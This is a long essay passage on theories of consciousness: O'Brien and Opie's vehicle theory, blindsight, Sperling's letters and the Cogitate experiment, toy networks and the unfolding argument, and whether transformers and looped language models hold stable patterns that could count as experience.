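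Dulany and colleagues asked people to mark the features that made a string look grammatical or ungrammatical. The rules implied by these marks were limited and imperfect, but together they predicted people's judgments without leaving anything significant to explain. In other experiments, people remembered pairs and triples of letters. Shanks and St. John concluded that fairly simple knowledge that people could report largely explained their performance.

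Even a clear case of unconscious learning would not necessarily refute O'Brien and Opie. A network can learn to classify strings by changing its weights, without representing any rule explicitly. O'Brien and Opie suggest that people consciously experience small groups of letters, that these experiences change the weights, and that the new weights alter which groups people notice next. People do not experience the weight changes themselves. An experiment would count against this account if it showed that a stable pattern of activity represented a rule that the person did not experience, but Reber's procedure can't show that.

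### Blindsight

Blindsight looks like a more direct threat, because patients respond to things they say they cannot see. In 1974 Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues found that a patient, D.B., could distinguish an X from an O in the blind part of his visual field. He insisted he was guessing, but when pressed he said the O felt "smooth" and the X "jagged". Another patient, E.Y., was almost completely blind on the affected side when asked what he *saw*, but his visual field was practically full when he was asked whether he was *aware* of something coming into view.

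O'Brien and Opie regard such feelings as limited experiences that might explain the patients' limited success. They had also relied on the suggestion that light was scattering into the healthy part of the visual field or that some visual cortex had survived. In their reply to commentators, they conceded that newer work had controlled for scattered light and made the idea of surviving cortex less plausible.

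They still objected to asking about awareness only after hundreds of trials. But by then experimenters had started asking one patient, G.Y., after every trial. In 1995 Weiskrantz and colleagues had him judge the direction of a moving spot and then press a key to report some awareness or none. When he reported none, he was right in as many as 90% of trials. Zeki and ffytche (1998) gave him four levels of awareness to choose from. In some blocks of trials he never reported any awareness, yet was right 70% or 80% of the time.

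But G.Y. used the scale oddly. He once remarked that his score for a faint stimulus should be "minus one or minus two", although the lowest score was supposed to mean no awareness. O'Brien and Opie suggest that he was using the lowest score for some weak experience. They also suggest that he might have felt an impulse to act that he wouldn't describe as visual. Networks that control action can receive visual signals by routes that bypass the damaged area.

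They find support for this in a 1993 experiment by Marcel, in which G.Y. reported a light by blinking, pressing a button or speaking. The table gives the percentage of lights he reported.

| Response | Before training | After training | When told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blink | 67.5 | 85 | 87.5 |
| Button | 62.5 | 70 | About 80 |
| Speech | About 60 | About 60 | About 80 |

In the first two columns, G.Y. was supposed to respond when he had an impression of a light. In the last, he was supposed to guess whether or not he consciously sensed one. Since guessing brought all three responses up to roughly the level of the trained blink, O'Brien and Opie infer that one experience guided both the blinks and the guesses. But one unconscious signal could also have guided both. O'Brien and Opie quote only the percentage of lights that G.Y. detected, which is not enough to measure his sensitivity,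 because a person who always says "yes" will detect every light and also report one on every blank trial.

Patients' willingness to say "yes" is also a problem in later work on blindsight. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey separated G.Y.'s sensitivity from his response bias. They found that he was more sensitive when choosing between two alternatives than when saying whether a stimulus was present, unlike people with normal vision tested near its threshold. This suggests that blindsight is not simply weak ordinary vision, but Ian Phillips has since argued that it is degraded conscious vision, which patients are reluctant to call seeing. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, acknowledge such critiques but still describe blindsight as a partial dissociation between consciousness and performance.

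Experiments on monkeys don't avoid the problem. Cowey and Stoerig trained monkeys whose visual cortex was damaged on one side to locate lights and to distinguish a light from a blank display. The monkeys could locate lights on the affected side that they classified as blanks. But the experimenters chose the response for "blank", and a monkey might use it to mean "not like the lights on my good side".

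### Memory for things nobody saw

In a 2017 experiment, Darinka Trübutschek, Dehaene and colleagues briefly showed people a masked square in one of many locations and asked several seconds later where it had been. People did better than chance even when they said they had not seen it. Researchers had long thought that working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds, required both consciousness and continuous neural firing.

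People who had not seen the square might have guessed its location at once and consciously remembered their guess. To check this, the experimenters recorded brain activity using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures magnetic fields outside the head. When people had seen the square, the experimenters could still decode its location from sensors over the back of the head, and rhythms over the frontal cortex showed a sustained change. When people remembered the location of a square they had not seen, this activity vanished. The experimenters proposed that temporary changes in synapses store the location while the neurons are silent, and that a later signal can reactivate the memory.

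A vehicle theory can accommodate people remembering something without experiencing it if the memory exists only in temporarily altered connection weights. O'Brien and Opie would expect such a memory to be unconscious, as workspace theorists would. Only the brief activity before the delay could count against the vehicle theory, if an unseen square had first produced a stable pattern. The recordings do not establish whether it did.

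### Sperling's letters

The search for experience without access starts from an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. He flashed three rows of four letters for 50 milliseconds and asked people to name as many as they could. They named between four and five, but said they had seen more. Sperling then sounded a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to indicate which row to report. People could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they hadn't known which row he would ask for, about nine of the twelve letters must still have been available when the tone sounded. If the tone came a second later, most of this advantage was gone.

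Block thinks people experience the specific shapes of nearly all the letters, although only about four can enter the system that makes contents available for report. He concludes that experience *overflows* access. A vehicle theorist can readily accept this, since networks in the visual system could form stable patterns for every letter even if the reporting system had room for only a few.

Access theorists can disagree. If access means availability, the person had access to each letter, because they could have reported it if the right tone had sounded. The experiment shows only that people can't report all the letters together. This reply suits a theory based on Block's word "poised" better than it suits Dehaene's theory, which requires a content to actually enter the workspace.

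Workspace theorists can reply that people experience only a few letters in detail, along with a general impression that the display is full of letters. Vincent de Gardelle, Jérôme Sackur and Sid Kouider tested this idea in 2009 by putting distorted letters in rows that participants did not have to report. Participants often believed they had seen only real letters. Their impression of a display full of letters was therefore partly wrong, but they may still have experienced particular shapes in those rows.

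On this view, the brain stores the letters unconsciously, and the tone selects some of them and makes them conscious. Claire Sergent and colleagues found some support for this in 2013. They showed people a faint striped patch and then drew attention to its location as much as 400 milliseconds after it had disappeared. The late cue made people more likely to say that they had seen the patch. Workspace and vehicle theorists both expect these reports, but a workspace theorist will say that the cue brought the patch into consciousness, and a vehicle theorist that it kept a fading experience from being forgotten. Michael Cohen and Dennett have argued that science can't study experiences that are cut off from every form of access. Block answers that we can infer such experiences if they are part of the best explanation of the behaviour and the brain data.

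### The Cogitate experiment

More recently, researchers have compared theories through adversarial collaborations, in which proponents of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on what results would count against each theory. The Cogitate collaboration brought together proponents of the workspace theory, proponents of integrated information theory, and researchers committed to neither. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (2023), and Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (*Nature*, 2025).

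The 256 participants did the same task while researchers recorded their brain activity in one of three ways. Of these, 120 had functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow, and 102 had MEG. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They watched for a few specified targets, so the researchers could also study the response to pictures that didn't matter for the task.

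| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about the picture? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas for category, clearly only the back for orientation |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Continuous activity at the back | Prefrontal ignition when the picture appears and disappears | Continuous activity at some sites at the back, prefrontal ignition only at the start |
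| Which areas synchronize? | Areas at the back, continuously | Prefrontal and category-specific areas, briefly | No continuous synchrony at the back, mixed evidence for brief prefrontal synchrony |

The electrodes provide the most detail. A computer program could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using activity at the back of the cortex, for about as long as the picture was shown. Its accuracy with prefrontal activity was about 70%, and lasted only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. Ferrante and colleagues could also decode which way a face was turned using activity at the back of the cortex, but not using activity from the prefrontal electrodes.

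The workspace theory's biggest problem was its prediction about the end of each picture. When a blank screen replaces a face, the person's experience changes, so the theory predicts a new ignition. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes responded as predicted both when the picture appeared and when it disappeared. A more exploratory analysis found one electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than predicted. The recordings were sensitive enough to detect ignition, since many prefrontal electrodes responded when pictures appeared and some visual areas responded at both times. A workspace theorist could say that people paid no attention to the blank screen, so it never entered the workspace, but would then have to explain how they were conscious that the picture had gone.

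Integrated information theory passed the preregistered test of continuous activity but not the test of continuous synchrony. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the cortex tracked how long the picture lasted. Of the 53 that responded selectively to faces, 8 did. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although people presumably still saw it turned that way. The theory's proponents can point out that only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to the synchrony test, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Proponents of the workspace theory can point out that an additional measure of connectivity fitted their prediction, although the preregistered one did not.

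Neither side gave up its theory. Ferrante and colleagues give no verdict and present the two camps' interpretations separately. They had recognized from the start that theorists could change their claims about where in the brain consciousness arises while keeping the core of the theory. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* concludes from this that expensive multi-year projects may fail to eliminate theories, because scientists normally revise them when the evidence goes against them. Revision is reasonable if the new version makes predictions that could also fail, but a theorist who only moves the workspace to wherever activity was found hasn't explained anything.

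The results bear on the vehicle/process distinction only indirectly. Ferrante and colleagues used clearly visible pictures so that nobody could blame a failed prediction on a weak signal, so they did not compare conscious with unconscious representations of the same picture or look for experiences that people couldn't access. Continuous activity at the back of the cortex fits O'Brien and Opie's theory, but it also fits a process theory such as Lamme's. The failure to find ignition in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappears counts against one proposal about how the brain broadcasts information, but it does not show whether consciousness requires broadcasting.

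### What the recordings measure

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the main lesson of Cogitate is about measurement. That lesson applies especially to a vehicle theory, because none of these experiments measures explicit representation directly. Priming shows that a hidden word affected later processing, but not whether it did so through a stable pattern or through activity that never settled. Decoding shows that an outside observer can extract information from a recording, but not that the brain encodes it in a physically discrete object or that any other network uses it.

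Steady activity doesn't prove that the pattern is stable either. Suppose an electrode picks up the combined activity of two neurons. One fires 10 times per second and the other 20, and then they swap. The pattern has changed, but the total is still 30. A change in the total would show that some firing rates had changed, but real electrodes pick up many neurons, so the change could come from a neighbouring network. Cogitate's other methods pool the activity of far more neurons. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* explains that different people took part in each branch of the study, so the researchers can't combine the recordings into a more detailed picture of a single brain.

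Some evidence connects stability with consciousness. Cleeremans and colleagues include stable neural activity among the candidate signatures of consciousness, but they warn that conscious perception often goes along with stronger signals, better performance, and later processes such as memory and report. Stability might therefore accompany consciousness because strong, attended signals tend to be stable, or because people keep a stimulus in mind to report it. To test O'Brien and Opie's theory, researchers would have to record most of the neurons in a single network, show that their constant firing rates carried a particular content, and then prevent other networks from using that content. The theory predicts that the person would still have the experience, but they would have no way to report it.

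## Finding the place of consciousness in a small network

The four-unit network, which corrects an error at unit 2 and settles into the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), is simple enough to experiment on with pencil and paper. We can read every value, cut any connection, and see whether this changes what a theory implies about consciousness in the network.

### Opening and closing a link

Suppose the four units are physical devices, and a one-way link carries signals from them to other networks that control speech, memory and movement. The network settles while the link is off, and then someone turns it on. Since nothing comes back along the link, the units' inputs, the weights and the pattern all stay the same. The only difference is that the other networks now receive the pattern.

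If consciousness depends on access, the pattern's content was not conscious while the link was closed, because nothing could report the pattern or act on it. The content is conscious once the link is open. O'Brien and Opie have to give the same verdict in both cases, because the pattern itself has not changed.

Access theorists can disagree about when the change happens. If availability is enough, it happens as soon as the link opens. Dennett would say it depends on whether the other networks do anything with the pattern. Dehaene would expect workspace neurons to ignite and send signals back, which requires a two-way link. Even then the pattern could stay the same, because a returning signal flips a unit only if it outweighs the unit's summed input, which has a strength of 3 in the settled network.

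Dan Lloyd's commentary on the 1999 article takes isolation further. He imagines scientists who built a brain less than a second ago, with apparent memories, and are about to shut it down. Lloyd thinks that for this moment the brain has the same experience as an ordinary brain in the same state, although its state lacks the usual causes and effects. The equivalent for the four units is to set them to the pattern by hand and destroy them before any unit updates. O'Brien and Opie could not go quite so far, because their patterns consist of constant firing rates, and a neuron needs time to have a rate.

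### Replacing the units with numbers

Next, we leave the link open and replace the four devices with a computer. The computer stores four values and six weights, and a program applies the network's updating rule to them. When the program picks unit 2, it changes the stored value from +1 to −1, just as the physical unit would have flipped. The computer sends the result to the same networks, which produce the same speech and movements.

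If the network is simulated on a computer, a workspace theorist has no reason to change the verdict on whether it has experiences, since the same contents reach the same systems. O'Brien and Opie do change their verdict, because they take a pattern of activation to be an object built from physically connected elements, each with a continuously variable physical property, such as a firing rate, at a certain level. The computer holds only symbols that describe such an object. They conclude that a simulated network has no stable patterns of activation and therefore no experiences.

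| Theory | Settled, link closed | Settled, link open | Simulated, link open |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Opie | Conscious | Conscious | Not conscious |
| Workspace theory | Not conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Higher-order theory | Not conscious | Conscious only if another network represents the pattern as the system's own state | Same as for the physical network |
| Recurrent processing theory | Conscious | Conscious | Conscious, if only the function of the feedback matters |
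| Integrated information theory | Conscious | Conscious | Depends on how the computer's parts affect each other, not on the program |

A process theorist could reject the simulation by adding that only certain materials can carry out the process, but process theories don't have to make such claims about implementation.

The table applies only the central criterion of each theory, and all of these theorists would require more before calling four on/off units conscious. A single link is hardly a workspace, since no messages compete to use it. For a higher-order theorist, a unit that switches on when the network has settled might only signal that an input is ready, without representing a state as one's own. In Lamme's theory, feedback organizes features into a scene, but these units have no features to organize. Proponents of integrated information theory would have to calculate which set of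 units forms the main complex.

O'Brien and Opie's theory requires the units to be neurons, or devices with the relevant physical structure, and the pattern to represent something. They argue that two shades of red look more alike than red and green because the corresponding patterns are closer together in the space of all patterns the network can produce. The four-unit network has only two stable patterns, which differ at every unit, so it could have at most two experiences. Because there are no stable patterns between these two, the account gives little idea of what either experience would be like.

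### Candidate places

The theories also disagree about where in the network to look.

| Place | Who looks there | In the four-unit network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody | Six values that stay the same throughout |
| Settling activity | Lloyd in 1999, Bruce Mangan, and David Rumelhart and colleagues when settling is slow | The changing values, including the error at unit 2 |
| Stable pattern | O'Brien and Opie | (+1, −1, +1, −1) |
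| Hidden layer | Lloyd in 1996 | Any units without direct contact with the outside |
| Workspace | Baars and Dehaene | Nothing, though the networks beyond the link might form one |
| Whole system | Proponents of integrated information theory | The four units and their connections |

The weights are a candidate because they hold the network's knowledge. Clapin objected that the weights should count as explicit under O'Brien and Opie's definition. For integrated information theorists, the weights matter as part of the whole because they determine how the units constrain each other.

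Rumelhart, a psychologist who helped found connectionism, and his colleagues suggested in 1986 that the contents of consciousness correspond to the average activity of a large subset of units over a few hundred milliseconds. If the network settles slowly, the average covers a series of patterns. Suppose it covers four moments, and unit 2 is +1 for two and −1 for the other two. The average is (+1, 0, +1, −1), a state the network was never in. On this proposal, someone could experience a blend of the error and its correction, whereas O'Brien and Opie allow an experience only of the corrected pattern.

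Mangan, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, thinks that networks that are still settling could account for vague and peripheral experiences. He also argues against restricting experience to settled networks. A network usually gives the most information once it has fully settled, so he thinks it would be strange if all the brain's unconscious networks stopped short of that point, and he says O'Brien and Opie offer no evidence that they do. Lloyd has a simpler reason for including settling activity. He borrows William James's comparison of consciousness to a bird's life of flights and perchings, and suggests that people are conscious during the flights too but can't remember or report them because they are so brief.

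Three years earlier, Lloyd had proposed a different restriction. According to O'Brien and Opie, he wrote in 1996 that it was possible "to identify conscious states of mind with the hidden layer exclusively". The hidden layer is the set of units between a network's input and its output. Activity in the input layer would then be a condition for sensory experience but not part of it. O'Brien and Opie describe Lloyd's proposal as a retreat from his earlier view that all activation patterns are conscious.

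The four-unit network has no separate layers, but we can approximate them by connecting units 1 and 4 to sensors and units 2 and 3 only to other units. On Lloyd's proposal, the experience would then involve only the values −1 and +1 at units 2 and 3. O'Brien and Opie would include the values at all four units.

The restriction would give Lloyd an answer to the problem of the retina, where stable patterns occur that nobody seems to experience. He could exclude the retina's light receptors because they are an input layer. But this answer is a problem for a vehicle theorist, because being hidden is a matter of position in a network and isn't intrinsic to the pattern. If someone connects unit 2 to a sensor whose signal happens to agree with its present value, unit 2 becomes an input unit without any change in its activity. Whether a layer is hidden also depends on where the network is taken to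 begin, since a layer that is hidden in the visual system as a whole may be the input layer of the network that recognizes faces.

### The simulated hurricane

O'Brien and Opie defend their verdict on simulations by arguing that a simulated stable pattern of activation is not a stable pattern of activation, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. A computer model of a hurricane produces no wind, however accurate it is, because the program works with numbers that represent wind speeds.

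But some simulated things are real instances of what they simulate. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 really adds them, and a person can really lose a game of chess on a simulated board. Whether a simulation is a real instance depends on whether the thing simulated requires a certain physical make-up or only certain operations. Vehicle theorists like O'Brien and Opie think consciousness is like the hurricane, while many process theorists think it is like addition. The hurricane comparison therefore explains what O'Brien and Opie's theory implies about simulations, but gives no reason to prefer that theory.

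O'Brien and Opie acknowledge in a note that simulating a neural network differs from simulating the weather, because one computational device is simulating another. They say that real properties go missing in both cases, though less obviously with networks, and give real-time performance and experience as examples. A process theorist will not grant that experience goes missing, so O'Brien and Opie's argument depends heavily on real-time performance.

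They point out that simulations process information much more slowly than real networks, even on fast computers. The slowness comes from a real difference in structure, because a conventional computer performs operations one at a time that a network performs all at once. If every unit connects to every other, updating n units once takes n(n − 1) multiplications, which is 12 for four units but 999,000 for a thousand.

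Slowness is weak evidence about experience, though. Updating all four units takes 12 multiplications and 8 additions, which a computer doing a billion operations per second finishes in 20 nanoseconds. A neuron that fires 50 times per second has 20 milliseconds between spikes, a million times as long. O'Brien and Opie would not treat this simulation's speed as a reason to call it conscious, so they can't use slowness to argue that a larger one is not. They have to appeal directly to the difference in structure.

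Their definition of a pattern of activation mentions two structural features: physical connections between the elements and a physical quantity that varies with the activation. A simulation with on/off units can come close to having the second. If a memory cell holds a high voltage for +1 and a low one for −1, its voltage carries the value about as directly as a physical unit's state would. But the simulation lacks the connections, because the cell for unit 1 affects the cell for unit 2 only when the processor reads one and writes to the other.

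Graded values also have no matching physical quantity in a computer's memory. Computers usually store whole numbers in binary, so 7 is 0111, 8 is 1000 and 3 is 0011. Going from 7 to 8 changes all four digits, while going from 7 to 3 changes only one. The physical states of the memory therefore don't vary smoothly with the numbers they represent, whereas a neuron's firing rate varies smoothly with its level of activation.

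In his commentary, the computer scientist Drew McDermott raised an intermediate case, a network of computers that each simulate one neuron. He complained that O'Brien and Opie had not said whether such a network would be conscious, and suspected that their intuitions were inconsistent. Their definition suggests an answer. Suppose each of four computers calculates its activation in binary but sends the others a voltage proportional to the result. Once the voltages are constant, the network consists of physically connected elements, each with a variable quantity at a steady level. What happens inside each computer shouldn't matter, because O'Brien and Opie leave out most of what happens inside a neuron. If the computers sent each other binary digits instead, the network would lack this pattern. A vehicle theorist therefore has to expect some result of this kind, although it would be surprising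 if experience depended on the kind of signal in the wires.

Dennett and Westbury are "baffled" by the idea that simulated networks lack the right sort of stability. A computer running a program can behave as a different, virtual machine, and they see no reason why a virtual machine's stability should matter less than an actual machine's. They are right that the simulation has some stability, because the four stored values stay constant after unit 2 flips, and any other program that reads them gets a steady input. The simulation therefore has everything that makes stability useful for communication. The only reply open to O'Brien and Opie is that they did not use usefulness as their criterion.

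### Unexplained causal powers

Cleeremans and Jiménez accuse O'Brien and Opie of borrowing the "mysterious" causal powers that John Searle attributes to biological systems. They say that without supporting arguments, the claim that stability produces experience in a brain but not in an artificial system is merely a matter of belief. They also object to the alternative, that any stable pattern in an artificial network is enough for experience, because they think it results in panpsychism, the view that consciousness is found almost everywhere.

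O'Brien and Opie have a good reply to part of this charge. They attribute the difference to a network's physical structure, not to its living tissue, and they specify what a simulation lacks.

They have more difficulty explaining why physical connections and quantities should matter to experience. Their best argument for linking patterns with experiences is that distances between patterns match similarities between experiences, as with colours. But the lists of numbers in a simulation have exactly the same distances between them. McDermott adds a related point, that any reasonable theory will represent colours in a space of this kind, so doing so doesn't require connectionism.

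O'Brien and Opie could answer that in a simulation these distances exist only relative to a code. Firing rates of 7 and 8 spikes per second are physically more alike than rates of 7 and 3, but the binary numeral for 7 is more like the numeral for 3 than the one for 8. A real pattern would then resemble what it represents in a way that the contents of a computer's memory do not. This gives physical structure a role that Searle's causal powers lack. But the answer concerns how the two systems represent colours, and a critic can accept it and still ask why only one of these ways of representing them comes with experience.

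### The small network argument

The four-unit network is small, but larger than it needs to be. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) claim that for each current model of consciousness there is a very small network that has the model's key features but is not conscious, and they give several examples.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | Small network that has it |
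|---|---|
| Recurrent signalling | Two neurons connected in both directions |
| Perception that guides action | A thermostat, modelled as one sensory neuron and one output neuron |
| Synchronous firing | Three connected neurons that fire together |
| Competition stabilized by resonance | Three input neurons, three competing neurons and one control neuron |
| Tononi and Edelman's complexity | Nine neurons in three groups |

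In the nine-neuron network, connections are strong within each group of three neurons and weak between groups, so each group forms a separate cluster. Each neuron's state consists of p binary digits, giving 2ᵖ possible states. The three neurons in a group agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. With three digits there are eight states, and agreement takes 100 + 50 + 25 = 175 milliseconds. The total stays below 200 milliseconds for any number of digits, so there is no limit to how complex the group can be.

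Real neurons could not follow this recipe for long. The eighth vote would have to take less than a millisecond, and a single spike lasts about that long. Much of the complexity also comes from the many states of each neuron rather than from the network. But seven digits already give 128 states, so the example still shows that some very small systems can meet a complexity criterion that sets no minimum size.

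Herzog and colleagues expect theorists to reply that something else is needed, such as attention or cognition. They answer that a few more neurons can provide attention through one extra input. Cognition isn't enough either, they argue, because a basic calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people can and presumably isn't conscious. The number of neurons alone can't be what is missing, since a chain of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a chain of three. They conclude that recurrence, complexity and the rest may be parts of a sufficient condition for consciousness, but that none is sufficient by itself. They offer the argument as a benchmark for future models and don't think that consciousness is beyond science.

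They do not discuss O'Brien and Opie, whose criterion is just as easy to meet. Two neurons that excite each other could meet it by settling into a steady rate of firing. Daniel Gilman, a commentator on the 1999 article, had already asked whether a network of 28 cells that was stable in a dish would be conscious, and "If so, of what?"

One response, which Herzog and colleagues attribute to Lamme, is to accept that each small network has some almost vanishing consciousness. They object that this makes it hard to explain how small consciousnesses combine. If we connect two conscious networks of three neurons each, there might be one consciousness, still two, or a new one for every group of neurons that now interact.

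O'Brien and Opie can accept the result more easily than most, because they think a person's experience is a sum of many separate elements, each produced by a different network. Connecting two networks would therefore not have to fuse their experiences. But they would still need a rule for counting networks. Two copies of the four-unit network joined by weak connections each settle much as before, but if the connections are strong enough, the state of one copy determines the state of the other, and the eight units could equally be counted as one network with a single pattern.

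Another response is to limit what a theory claims. Chalmers defines a neural correlate under conditions that include the normal functioning of the rest of the brain. Someone who proposes recurrent signalling as a correlate in this sense claims only that it distinguishes conscious from unconscious contents in a working brain, so two neurons in a dish are not a counterexample. This defence isn't available to O'Brien and Opie, or to anyone else who *identifies* experience with a property that a small network can have.

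The argument also relies on our confidence that the small networks are not conscious. Herzog and colleagues write that one "would not like" to assign consciousness to them, which is an intuition rather than a finding. Most people share this intuition, and it can reasonably count against a theory. But if experiments on people strongly supported the theory, that might be a reason to give the intuition up.

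### The unfolding argument

A small network can meet a theory's criterion for consciousness while doing almost nothing that we associate with consciousness. In *The unfolding argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, including Herzog, (2019) consider the opposite case, a network that behaves just like a conscious system but fails the criterion. They argue against what they call causal structure theories, such as integrated information theory and recurrent processing theory, which identify consciousness with a pattern of causal connections. On these theories, they say, systems with feedback are always conscious and systems that only pass signals forward never are.

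Their argument depends on unfolding a recurrent network into a feedforward one that behaves the same way. For the four-unit network, we fix the order in which the units update and make a new layer of four units for each step. In each layer, the unit whose turn it is takes the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs from the previous layer, and the other three copy their values from that layer. A run of T steps becomes a network of 4T units in which signals only move forward.

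For example, one round in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 takes four steps and so needs 16 units. The starting state (+1, +1, +1, −1) comes in as input:

| Layer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

For each of the sixteen possible starting states, the last layer contains the pattern that the original network has after four steps. Longer runs need more units. At 100 steps per second, an hour takes 360,000 steps and 1,440,000 units. That is impractical for a brain, but the argument requires only that it be possible in principle.

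Suppose a recurrent system and its unfolded twin both control a voice, and both say they see a red ball. If a causal structure theorist admits that the twin is conscious, the theory is false. If the theorist denies it, no behavioural experiment could show who is right, because the two systems behave identically. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. They contrast these theories with ones that explain consciousness by functions, such as access to a global workspace, that many different patterns of connection could perform.

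Unfolding changes what O'Brien and Opie's theory implies about the network, even though theirs is not a causal structure theory in this sense, because a feedforward network can have stable patterns too. If the input to the unfolded network stays constant, every layer holds its values steady, including the first, where unit 2 has the wrong value. The error was a passing state in the original network and was not experienced, but here it is a stable pattern, so on their theory its content may be an experience. Two systems with the same behaviour would then have different experiences, which is what Doerig and colleagues object to.

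Functional theories may not escape the argument either. Workspace theorists care about processes between input and output, such as competition and broadcast, as well as behaviour. If Dehaene insists that ignition needs a self-sustaining loop, an unfolded workspace has no ignition, and he faces the same choice as Lamme. Only theorists who judge consciousness by input and output alone are completely safe from the argument.

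This breadth is a reason to examine the premises. One is that only an experiment that looks inside two systems with the same input and output can tell them apart. Another is that looking inside doesn't count, because researchers can't use brain activity as a sign of consciousness until they know how the two are related. The blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2020) summarizes a defence of integrated information theory that rejects this second premise. The defenders think it is fair to use what we know about the internal structure of human beings when comparing a person with a black box, and they accuse their opponents of assuming behaviourism and functionalism from the start.

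The defenders reasonably point out that researchers can compare reports with brain activity in people, find the theory that best explains the match, and then apply it to systems whose reports they don't yet trust. If recurrence in human brains accompanied reported experience in every test, that would be some evidence against consciousness in the unfolded twin. The evidence would be weak if another property, such as a function the twin also performs, fitted the human results equally well.

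Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reply that integrated information theory undermines its own foundations. They argue that experience has no causal power on this theory, since a system's reports would be the same with or without it, and so we can't trust what people report about their experience. But the theory's axioms, its starting claims about what every experience is like, rest on such reports.

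This is a little too quick, because human reports could depend on human experience even if a differently built system could produce the same words without it. Similarly, a fuel gauge in a working car is reliable even though someone could build a car in which a timer moved the needle in exactly the same way. But a driver who doubts the gauge can check the tank with a dipstick, while a defender of integrated information theory has to trust human reports without any independent check on experience. Everyone else who studies consciousness has to do the same, but most functional theorists don't also hold that a twin could say the same things and be wrong.

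## Finding the place of consciousness in language models and brain-like chips

A language model is also a network of simple units, but it is much harder to search for consciousness than a network of four units. Its computation runs mostly in one direction, and the machines that run it often handle many conversations at once. So there are more places to look, and it is less clear what counts as one system.

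### What a transformer stores and computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token the model has a vector, a long list of numbers that passes from layer to layer. One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the vector as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is there. After the last layer, the model uses it to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. If the text so far is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the vector at "is" gives "8" the highest score.

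Some parts of a layer work on the vector at a single token. Others, called attention, bring in information from earlier tokens. Each layer derives a "key" and a "value" from every token's vector, and attention uses the keys to set how much of each value a later token receives. If two earlier tokens have values of 10 and 2, and attention gives them weights of ¾ and ¼, the later token receives 8. Keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the software keeps them in a cache. After the model produces a token, the software adds it to the text and feeds it back to the model as input.

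| Component | Could it be a stable pattern? | Could it take part in a workspace? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, they are not activity | Only by shaping what the activations do |
| Activations | Not in a standard forward pass, which never settles | Yes, if many later parts can use them |
| Cached keys and values | They stay constant, but as a stored record | Yes, once attention retrieves them |
| Generated text | It lasts, but outside the network | Yes, by carrying a result from one pass to the next |

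The activations are the obvious place to look for consciousness in a language model, but they do not settle as those of the four-unit network do. Each layer runs once per token and passes its result to the next, and the last vector is final only because there are no more layers.

The cache is a harder case for O'Brien and Opie. Unlike connection weights, it has a separate entry for each token, and the entries stay constant for the whole conversation. Gurnee and colleagues compare attention to the storage of human memories in temporarily altered synapses. O'Brien and Opie could use this comparison to argue that the cache is a memory rather than a pattern of activation. But then the cached information would be unconscious because it is inactive, whereas they excluded the information in weights because it lacks a discrete carrier.

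### Language models that settle

Some language models do run the same layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two layers turn the text into vectors, e. The next four form a block that runs in a loop, starting from a random state s₀:

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁)

The last two layers turn the final state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the text passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

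A made-up example with single numbers shows why the block receives e again on every loop. Suppose each new state is half the old one plus e, with e = 1. Starting from 0, the states are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and approach 2. Starting from 10, they are 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and also approach 2. With e = 3, the states approach 6 from any start. The final state therefore depends on the input and not on the random start. Without e in the rule, every state would shrink towards 0 and the input would make no difference.

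Geiping and colleagues chose this design because earlier work had found that it encourages convergence to a steady state that doesn't depend on the starting state. But when they tracked the states of their trained model, they found some "orbiting" rather than converging in response to prompts that required numerical reasoning. The last two layers use the state reached after the number of loops the user has chosen, whether or not it has settled.

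*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines settling precisely. A state h* is a fixed point if running the block on it returns h*, and it is stable if every state that starts close enough to h* converges to it. The paper treats stable fixed points as stable internal representations that mark the end of the model's reasoning, and considers them desirable because extra loops then do no harm.

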